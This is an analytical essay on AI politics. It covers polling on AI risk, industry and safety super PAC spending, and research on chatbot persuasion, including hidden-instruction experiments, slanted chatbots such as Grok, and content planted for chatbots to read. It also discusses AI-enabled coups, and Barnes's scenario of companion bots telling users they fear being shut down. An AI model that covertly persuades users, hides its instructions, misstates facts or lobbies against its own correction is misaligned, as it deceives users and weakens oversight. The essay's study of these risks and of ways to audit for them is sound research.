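The 67% figure is hard to reconcile with Seismic's own account of its work. People cite a report as its source, but that report is based on a single survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries in June 2025. One survey can't show a two-year fall, so the figure almost certainly came from a different poll. The Seismic Foundation's press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), announced that concern about AI was close to becoming mainstream. Four months later, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which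 two Seismic staff wrote with two other people, cited the same report as evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%.

The most likely explanation is that someone compared answers to two different questions. The extinction polls show that a change of wording alone can produce a 30-point gap. YouGov's repeated question is the better guide, and it shows the same level of concern in mid-2025 as in late 2023. Campaigners should stop using the 67% and 36% figures together unless someone can show that both came from the same question.

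Seismic's evidence that AI has low salience is much stronger. In its five-country survey, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed each person four messages at a time and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and extinction came last.

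This method compares messages and doesn't measure how many people believe each one. Someone who is terrified of extinction from AI may still find a message about her son's job more compelling. That is consistent with The Argument's finding that 25% of voters thought such extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's political data work, compared this with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. If he is right, a serious AI accident could quickly lead people to vote on a belief they now hardly act on.

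### Other countries

People outside the United States often see AI more favourably than Americans do. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. An earlier Ipsos survey, described in Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, found that three quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trusted AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that the direction in which opinion is changing also differs widely between countries.

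Yet Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found more concern than excitement overall. American super PACs have never advertised in most of those countries. This is further evidence that American donors didn't create public unease about AI, though some of the groups these donors fund also campaign abroad.

AI may also be becoming a higher priority for the public. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm unrelated to the American campaign group of a similar name. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. That is far above The Argument's 6%, but people may choose AI more readily when thinking about the next five years than when deciding how to vote.

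### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district

The clearest contest between the two sides took place in Manhattan in June 2026, when Alex Bores ran for an open seat in Congress. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to defeat him, and groups that favour stricter AI laws then supported him.

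Sledge calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the congressional primaries. Leading the Future and its affiliates spent about $8.1 million of the $21.3 million, which leaves roughly $13 million on his side. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) reports a much higher figure from Leading the Future, which said Anthropic's allies had spent $21 million through five super PACs to help him. By either figure, Bores's supporters outspent his attackers. Leading the Future's figure may include groups outside the two networks that Sledge counted, or it may be an exaggeration.

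Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. With 87% of ballots counted, Lasher led Bores by 39.1% to 35%, or about 4,300 votes (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). By then Bores's side had spent more than $350 for each vote he received.

The result doesn't show how much the spending mattered, because nobody knows how Bores would have done without it. The side backing him had more money and still lost, so the result doesn't prove that the industry's money won the race. But his opponents included a grandson of President Kennedy and George Conway, a well-known critic of Trump, and without the pro-safety groups' millions he might have finished far behind them. The attacks may even have helped him, since he was campaigning on a promise to be tough on AI companies and an AI super PAC was trying to stop him.

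Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, wanted Lasher to succeed him, and so did Governor Kathy Hochul, the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and much of the local party establishment. Such backing did not guarantee victory. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) reports that all three candidates Mayor Zohran Mamdani endorsed beat opponents closer to the party establishment that night. But Mamdani stayed out of the 12th district race. Israel also mattered less there than in other New York races, where it had divided Democrats, because Lasher and Bores held similar views on it.

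The race may matter less to voters than to the politicians Leading the Future hoped to deter. A legislator who watched it could conclude that writing an AI safety law attracts millions of dollars in hostile advertising, but might also notice that it attracted even more money in support.

### How many votes an advertisement moves

Experiments suggest that either side's advertisements will have small effects. The political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, with 34,000 participants and 49 real advertisements. They randomly assigned people to watch a campaign advertisement or an unrelated one, then asked them about the candidates. They reported in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020) that seeing a campaign advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points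 on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intentions was less than one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. The effects differed little between advertisements that attacked and those that praised, or according to who had paid for them.

These results may understate what advertising can do in a race for Congress, because almost everyone already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Voters in a primary often know little about the candidates and can't use party labels to choose between them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments on campaigning and estimated that its average effect on vote choice in general elections was about zero, but found signs of larger effects in primaries and referendums. Such effects may not last. When Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when and where television advertisements ran early in the 2006 race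 for governor of Texas, support for the advertised candidate rose noticeably and then fell back within about a week.

Bores lost by roughly four points. Seeing one advertisement once would be unlikely to shift the vote that much, although months of advertising might in a primary where voters had few other cues. But both sides advertised, so their effects would have partly cancelled out. The research gives little reason to think that Leading the Future's $8.1 million decided the race.

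All of these studies concern messages that people watch or hear, and a conversation with a chatbot may work differently.

### The general election

A week before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The figure therefore leaves out any advertising spending in the final week.

One survey suggested that AI money had become a liability for candidates. Three quarters of the more than 3,000 likely voters surveyed in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had accepted money from an AI super PAC, and a quarter said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centres (Landymore, 2026, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*).

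There are good reasons to discount these answers. Guardrails Action, which ran the survey, campaigns against the industry, and people are poor at predicting how one fact would change their vote. Super PACs can't legally donate to candidates, and many voters would never learn who paid for the advertisements. Few voters had an obvious party to switch to. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

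In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer's main funder also supports AI safety groups, though the second conclusion hardly favors them.

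Counting each side's winners would reveal little about the effect of its money. A group can win most of its races by backing candidates in safe seats, and a national swing to the Democrats helped nearly all of their candidates, whoever paid for the advertisements. The industry spent the most in the general election on Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. The nickname "Data Center Darline" may have hurt her, but Republicans also lost in many other places.

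### What happened to the law

Legislators have not simply followed public opinion, which favors stricter AI laws than the United States has. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 75% of Americans wanted more AI regulation and 4% wanted less. Quinnipiac found in September that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

Federal policy moved mostly in the other direction. The Senate refused in 2025 to block state AI laws, and that December President Trump tried to achieve a similar block by executive order. According to Janssen, the order told the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, because the department has to persuade a court.

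Some states regulated AI despite this opposition. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order and a month after Leading the Future targeted Bores as a warning to others. Like California's SB 53, the law applies only to the largest AI companies. They must publish a yearly account of how they assess and reduce risks, and disclose serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements.

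In a June 2025 poll, 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill, and it passed both chambers of the legislature easily. Its sponsors had wanted maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but they ended up with $1 million and $3 million. The official reason was to match California's law, though the industry had also been pushing back. Politicians could cut the fines by 90% without losing much public support because few voters knew how large they were.

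Lobbyists get that kind of opening when the public pays little attention to an issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* points to research showing that elites and institutions largely determine policy in those conditions. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared nearly 1,800 proposed US policy changes with polls from 1981 to 2002. Once they had accounted for the preferences of rich people and organised interest groups, the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, so the public often gets what it wants anyway.

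The public also has less firm views on the details of AI policy that matter most to the industry. When YouGov asked whether the federal government should stop states from passing their own AI laws, 40% were opposed, 31% were in favour and 30% weren't sure. The same people wanted more regulation by a huge margin. A politician who votes to override state laws can tell them that he supports a strong national standard, and many will have no settled opinion that would lead them to object.

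Money has therefore probably influenced legislators more than voters, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. Trump and his advisers wanted light regulation for their own reasons, including competition with China, and might have issued the same order without Leading the Future. Legislators also defied the industry when the public paid enough attention, as the Senate did in 2025. According to Transformer, the midterms have made strong AI legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it.

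## Can AI systems change people's minds unnoticed?

Unlike a television advertisement, a chatbot can find out why someone disagrees and answer that objection. In experiments, people who argued with a chatbot for ten minutes often changed their minds. But researchers usually paid them to have the conversation, and many knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. An AI company that wanted to calm the public about AI risk would mostly have to influence customers who had opened the app to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet. The best test so far of this kind of influence found a very small effect.

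### Openly persuasive chatbots

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Between them, almost 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, a persuasive conversation moved people 9.4 points further towards the model's side than they would have moved without it. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about 9 points, while a 200-word message written by the same model moved them 6.1.

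The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Giving it information about the user added less than half a point, so fears of propaganda tailored to each voter look exaggerated for now. Training a model with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points if they initially disagreed.

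Campaign groups with little money, not just large companies, could use these methods, and so could their opponents. The researchers had a small, freely available model write at least twelve replies at each turn, then sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made the small model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

People are harder to move on subjects they already know well. In an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, about 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). One conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. According to Brewminate, the shift averaged about ten points in similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, and was at least ten points on a Massachusetts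 proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Participants in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people, but compared only four of the models with advertisements. A chatbot conversation raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. When the message opposed a higher minimum wage, a conversation shifted opinion by 13.6 points and an advertisement by 5.9. The 5.9 figure is the least reliable because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement, and the researchers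 had to adapt a result from an earlier study.

That comparison favours the chatbots in one respect, because the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation, while the advertisements lasted a minute at most. A campaign can also show an advertisement to people who never asked for it, but it can't make them talk to a chatbot.

Chatbots are also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations in which chatbots or people tried to persuade someone. The chatbots moved opinion by 12.9 points compared with a non-political chat. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. About eight hours of coaching, including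 practice against the chatbot that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Changing an opinion takes no effort, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to act. They told the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, talking to these chatbots raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral subject. The petitions covered issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare.

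The chatbots that changed the most minds differed from those that collected the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. The AI risk movement has many more sympathisers than activists, so a chatbot could help it recruit activists without changing anyone's mind. It could also quietly hold the movement back if it discussed the danger with worried users but never mentioned that they could write to their senator.

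Most of the effect on opinions wears off. In the *Science* study on what makes models persuasive, between 36% and 42% of the shift produced by GPT-4o remained after a month. When researchers questioned people again five to ten months after the contest with the debaters, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect.

### Many claims, some of them false

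Chatbots seem to persuade largely by making many factual claims. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use one of eight strategies. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model could use any approach. Telling stories and appealing to moral values worked less well. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

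The contest with the debaters points to the same conclusion. The chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the chatbots to replies as short and slow as a debater's, the chatbots made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. But the limit also cut the number of words, so the result doesn't show that the claims alone made the difference. Chen and colleagues also found that asking for facts and evidence didn't help overall. It helped Anthropic's Claude but nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5.

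Accuracy tends to fall when a model makes more claims, possibly because a model that has to make twenty or so claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones. In the *Science* study, 81% of all claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of methods, 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims probably didn't make the models more persuasive, because telling one model to make things up produced more falsehoods but no more persuasion.

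People rarely notice when a persuader makes false claims. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the other person suspected lying. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o could increase people's belief in conspiracy theories, but that telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced this ability. Developers can give a model such instructions, but this doesn't help if the person writing them is trying to mislead.

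Even accurate arguments "can still mislead by omission", according to David Rand, a senior researcher on both the *Science* study and the election experiments (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). A chatbot defending the AI industry could truthfully tell users that experts disagree about extinction and that many past fears about technology were wrong. If it left out that the heads of leading AI companies have signed a warning about extinction, it could mislead users even though a fact-checker would find no false claims.

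### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

In stealth persuasion, a chatbot argues for a position during ordinary use without telling the user it was instructed to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service to test stealth persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could import their preferences from a chatbot they already used, and they had four weeks to get used to the new one.

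In August 2026, researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. Two groups used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and one of those had an openly persuasive conversation at the end. The third group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each user's existing opinion of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. It could raise UBI at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes. The researchers paid all participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

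They chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it, so opinions should have been easy to move. An AI company might also want to promote it. Sam Altman chairs a nonprofit that has studied UBI as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

The chatbot had trouble finding chances to bring up UBI, and after five weeks it had mentioned UBI to only a third of the group. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home screen. This helped, but by the end the chatbot had still mentioned UBI to only 60% of the group.

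The hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The true effect of the hidden instruction could plausibly be anything from zero to twice the estimate, and the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect.

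### Low reach and weak messages

The hidden instruction could have failed because too few people saw the arguments or because the arguments didn't persuade those who did. Velez and colleagues estimated both exposure and persuasion. The instruction raised the share of people who saw an argument for the chatbot's assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of about 0.034 SD by this share gives about 0.068 SD for the people the instruction reached, allowing for rounding.

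Even if the chatbot had reached everyone, its effect would only have doubled, to less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Weak messages explain the rest of the gap. In a typical conversation that mentioned UBI, the chatbot spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested they would offer many openings to bring up UBI had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected to offer few, but they changed their minds no more.

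Some users noticed that something was wrong. Those whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were more likely to say that it felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But these differences were only 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so most of these users probably noticed nothing. As a group, they trusted the service about as much as the other users did and sent about as many messages. People who had the open conversation were far more likely to recognise it as persuasion, which suggests that users would soon notice if a company pushed harder.

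Persuasion is less effective when people notice it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less successful with those who thought it was politically biased. Orchinik and Rand found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) that a general warning before the conversation also helps protect people.

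### Reasons the true effect could be larger or smaller

The effect in the field experiment may be larger than a company could achieve with a hidden instruction. Unlike most users, participants were paid to have ten conversations a week with a chatbot and saw a home screen designed to get them talking about economics. UBI also comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, so a chatbot would have fewer chances to argue about them. Users would also have firmer views on those topics.

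In other ways, a determined company could persuade people more effectively than the study's chatbot did. The researchers changed only the model's instructions, which they deliberately kept mild, while a company could train the model itself to persuade and have it draw on biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and someone who had relied on it for years might trust it more. Participants had also agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive material. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up because the initial effect was so small, so nobody knows whether it lasted.

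Coefficient Giving, the AI risk movement's largest donor, paid for this experiment and for Chen and colleagues' comparison with advertisements. A donor who wanted to frighten people about AI would have preferred a large effect. But Coefficient Giving's main funder, Moskovitz, has invested in Anthropic, which benefits if people believe that chatbots can't secretly manipulate them. The researchers published their main analysis plan before collecting results and listed their departures from it, which makes it harder for a donor's wishes to affect the findings.

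### How many conversations it would take

Suppose one open conversation moves participants by 21 points, as in the UBI experiment. To move the population's average opinion by 5 points, a company would need about a quarter of people (5 ÷ 21) to have one.

This is optimistic for the company, because the chatbot in the experiment always argued against the person's existing view. A company with a single message would waste some conversations on people who already agreed with it. If half the public agreed at the start and the chatbot talked to people at random, the company would need to reach about half the population.

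The company's effect on people's opinions would also fade. The table applies the rates of fading from the two British studies that questioned people again later. Those studies covered different issues, so the table's results are rough.

| Time since the conversation | Effect still left | Points moved among people who had it | Share of the population needed for a 5-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All of it | 21 | 24% |
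| One month | About 40% | About 8 | About 60% |
| Five to ten months | About 15% | About 3 | Impossible with one conversation each |

A company could get around this by timing the conversations just before a vote, or by repeating them.

A chatbot trying to change people's political views would still need them to talk about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. About 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. These figures understate the opportunity because they count conversations, not people. If each conversation had a 0.5% chance of being about an election, someone who had 80 conversations in eight weeks would have about a one in three chance of discussing an election at least once. But in practice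 a few keen users probably account for many of these conversations, and they tend to be the hardest to persuade. A chatbot could reach a quarter of its users over a few months, but it would have to turn nearly every political question into an open argument, and people would notice.

### Grok and other slanted chatbots

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began making claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. This was a poor way to persuade people, because users noticed it at once and shared screenshots. But it showed how quickly one change can affect what very many people read.

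An earlier episode is more worrying because the change was harder to notice. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without permission, and the company reversed it. Someone who asked Grok about misinformation during that time could have received an answer that looked normal but left out a few sources. Users found out only because Grok would show them its instructions.

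Chatbots might also favour their makers without being told to. Steven Lehr and colleagues (2025) gave four popular models word-association tasks and found that they strongly preferred to link positive words with their own companies and chief executives rather than with competitors. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the models through the programming interface, where the models often didn't seem to identify themselves correctly. But word associations are weak evidence of what a chatbot would say if asked whether its maker was behaving safely.

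A slanted answer is likely to have more effect when the user has chosen the subject. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly took either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 SD, five times the effect of the hidden UBI instruction, and about 0.1 SD remained three weeks later. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant that suggested text for one side changed both what they wrote and what they later said they believed, and most didn't notice its bias.

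This is probably the most realistic way for an AI company to influence opinion on AI risk. Its AI system could give a reassuring answer when someone asked whether AI was dangerous, without needing to bring up the subject in unrelated conversations.

Outside auditors could watch for this by asking each chatbot the same questions every week and looking for sudden changes. A hidden topic would be harder to find. The altered chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who sent a hundred ordinary messages would see it three or four times and might not find that suspicious. An auditor who already suspected the topic could ask about jobs and taxes and find it much faster.

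To detect omissions, auditors would need to decide in advance which facts a fair answer should contain. They could ask identical questions about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and check whether each chatbot was less critical of its own maker. Lehr's results suggest that auditors should use the same apps as customers, since the version for programmers may behave differently. They should also use accounts that look ordinary, or collect conversations from volunteers, in case a company gives special treatment to users it recognises as auditors.

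### Text planted for chatbots to read

Someone who doesn't control a chatbot can still try to influence it by publishing material for it to find, as the operators of the news site Acutus seem to have done.

The best-known large example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publish millions of articles a year but have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) asked different questions and found false claims in only about 5% of answers. NewsGuard had built its questions around the network's false stories, which probably explains much of the difference. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, chatbots mostly cited the network on subjects that reputable sources had barely covered.

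If Alyukov is right, planted articles would have little effect on what chatbots say about extinction, because so many other people have written about it. They could have more effect on what chatbots say about a small nonprofit or a bill in a state legislature, which are the kinds of subjects Acutus wrote about.

Auditors could record which websites chatbots cite on AI policy and find out who owns them. They could also ask the same question with and without a suspicious site among the sources to see whether the answer changes. To learn how easily a chatbot picks up planted text, they could publish a harmless invented fact on a new website and time how long the chatbot takes to repeat it.

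### Feeds and fake accounts

Social media platforms can influence people by choosing whose posts they see. Experiments on this have had mixed results. During the 2020 US election, in a study that Meta helped run, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of the usual ranked ones. After three months, this had greatly changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

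Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect among about 5,000 American users of X in 2023. People who switched from a chronological feed to X's ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues over seven weeks. Switching the ranking off didn't move people back, apparently because they had started following conservative activists and kept seeing their posts.

These experiments measured the effects of a platform's normal ranking system. None of them tested hiding a single subject, such as warnings about AI, so they can't show what a platform could achieve by doing so. Hiding posts would be harder to notice than a slanted chatbot, because users don't know which posts they have missed.

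Besides posting from matched accounts, auditors could ask volunteers to share what appears in their feeds. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of more than 1,200 volunteers without the company's help, so outsiders can also test how different rankings affect opinion. European law lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

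Fake accounts can make an opinion seem more common than it is. Before the 2016 US election, a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency ran thousands of them. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,500 American Twitter users and found no meaningful relationship between exposure to these accounts and changes in the users' opinions or votes. 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and they were mostly strong Republicans who needed little persuading.

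AI could make fake accounts more effective, because each one can now hold a conversation. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Some of the chatbots used invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. According to a draft of the results, the chatbots changed minds several times more often than human commenters did. The forum's users learned of the experiment only when the researchers told the moderators, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish. The rate would probably be much lower elsewhere, because these users had asked for counterarguments. Still, the experiment shows that people can argue with a machine for months without realising it.

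Investigators usually expose networks of fake accounts through what the accounts have in common, such as creation dates, posting times and shared links. AI makes it easy to vary the wording of posts, so comparing texts will work less well than it used to. Platforms have better evidence, including login records and the devices each account uses, but outsiders rarely see it.

### No test on AI risk itself

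No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued about whether AI could cause a catastrophe and then measured their opinions. The 707 issues in the *Science* study may include some about AI, but its main results combine all the issues. One of the petitions in the study of political actions opposed facial recognition, which is a different concern from catastrophe.

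The two closest pieces of evidence each address only part of the question. The experiments on extinction warnings described earlier (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*) tested opinion on AI risk but used news headlines. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a post on LessWrong, describes a chatbot built to convince people of the danger, which asks users to rate how much it changed their minds. Its developer worries about selection effects. People who finish the conversation and rate it may have been sympathetic from the start, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much the chatbot contributed.

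As with UBI, most people give AI risk little thought, so their opinions may be fairly easy to move. Chatbot users have an obvious reason to ask about AI, which would give a company more natural openings to influence them than it had with UBI. But a chatbot that plays down the dangers of AI serves its maker's commercial interests, and users who realise this may trust it less.

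## Would more advanced AI remove the protection allies give?

Powerful people have usually needed a lot of help to suppress or shape opinion. The FBI needed agents to bug Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, and cigarette makers needed scientists to cast doubt on the evidence about cancer. Build American AI's marketing agency needed video makers to read its scripts, and the public learned about the campaign because the agency tried to hire a journalist. An agency that could generate convincing videos with AI would not have needed to approach her.

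Some researchers worry that AI will make most of these helpers unnecessary. If they are right, allies may be able to do much less for the AI risk movement than they did for earlier movements.

1. Anyone who wants to suppress a movement or persuade a whole population needs help from many people, such as police officers, clerks, lawyers, writers and engineers.
2. Those people can refuse, work slowly or leak. Influential allies protect a movement largely by encouraging them to do so and by acting on what they reveal.
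3. AI can do a growing share of this work, and its owners can train it to obey.
4. A few companies and governments control the most capable AI.
5. So those companies and governments may become able to suppress or persuade without the people through whom allies work, and protection that held in the past may fail.

An AI only as good as an ordinary police analyst or press officer would still matter if it never refused an order or called a reporter.

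### Where the argument comes from

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail that the powerful depend on ordinary people. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even collecting taxes relies on most people complying voluntarily. This need has given rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. If a state got most of its revenue by taxing AI companies' profits, it would have little reason to care whether its citizens were represented.

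More advanced AI could remove the protection allies give without anyone planning it. Companies replace workers because it pays, then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more. Workers also lose the power to strike, which would weaken unions, one of the few allies that could bring large crowds to the AI risk movement.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to force, and also supports the claim about control of the strongest AI. It describes three ways a small group could seize a country. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that an army deploys after they pass security tests. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning,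 hacking, weapons design and persuasion.

A ruler who could seize a country could easily silence a campaign, which is a much smaller aim. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a dictator with police drones and robots that follow every order and put down uprisings. The campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied were much more likely to win where members of the security forces defected, and these machines would not defect.

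*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written before Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, supports the claim that AI could replace human persuaders. He imagined programs that test which messages work, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say. He expected both these tools and the defences against them to improve gradually, so he did not think the tools would drive the world insane. But he thought that even a modest decline in how well society reasons could be serious if it came just as society had to deal with AI. He expected large groups to benefit most because they have more money and data for building such tools.

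The other essay is *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) by Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. Barnes argued that persuasion is limited mainly by the time one person can spend talking to another. A friend or spouse probably influences someone's views far more than an advertisement does. No campaign has enough people to befriend every voter, but an AI company could give each voter an AI friend.

Barnes considered two products that might do this. One was a companion that people became attached to, with about as much influence over their opinions as a charismatic partner. The other was an assistant so reliable on everyday questions that people also trusted it on questions they couldn't check, and let it choose their news. She gave each a 30% chance of being technically possible at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans. She gave a 15% chance to an AI that about half of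 the people who talked to it would come to trust more than their other sources, even after a warning that it might lie. She called these "very made-up numbers".

In one of her pessimistic scenarios, companies threatened with AI regulation they dislike use their companion bots to win sympathy. Users hear that their companion is afraid the law will get it modified or shut down. A senator who supported the law would then have to persuade millions of voters who had heard the case against it from their closest confidant.

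### How much protection did reluctant helpers give?

The record is mixed on whether people's refusals and leaks protected movements in the past, as the argument assumes. Hundreds of FBI agents knew about parts of COINTELPRO during its fifteen years, yet the public learned of it because outsiders burgled an FBI office. Departing OpenAI employees signed agreements not to criticise the company, and it took years for someone to refuse and talk about it. Most people do what their employer asks, especially if they see only a small part of the work.

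If helpers seldom protected anyone, AI would remove less protection than the argument suggests, but a few refusals have had large effects. One whistleblower's copies of Brown & Williamson's files started the release of the tobacco papers. An employer that relies on thousands of people has to worry that any of them could refuse or leak, which probably prevents some abuses without anyone hearing about it.

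Automation also leaves evidence. An instruction to an AI system is usually text that somebody can copy and a court can demand, whereas a spoken order to a person may leave no trace. Outsiders could read Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources and the editing system behind Acutus because the operators had left both exposed. More careful operators could avoid that mistake, but they would still have records to hide or destroy, and investigators with legal powers might get to those records first.

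### Facial recognition and protest in China

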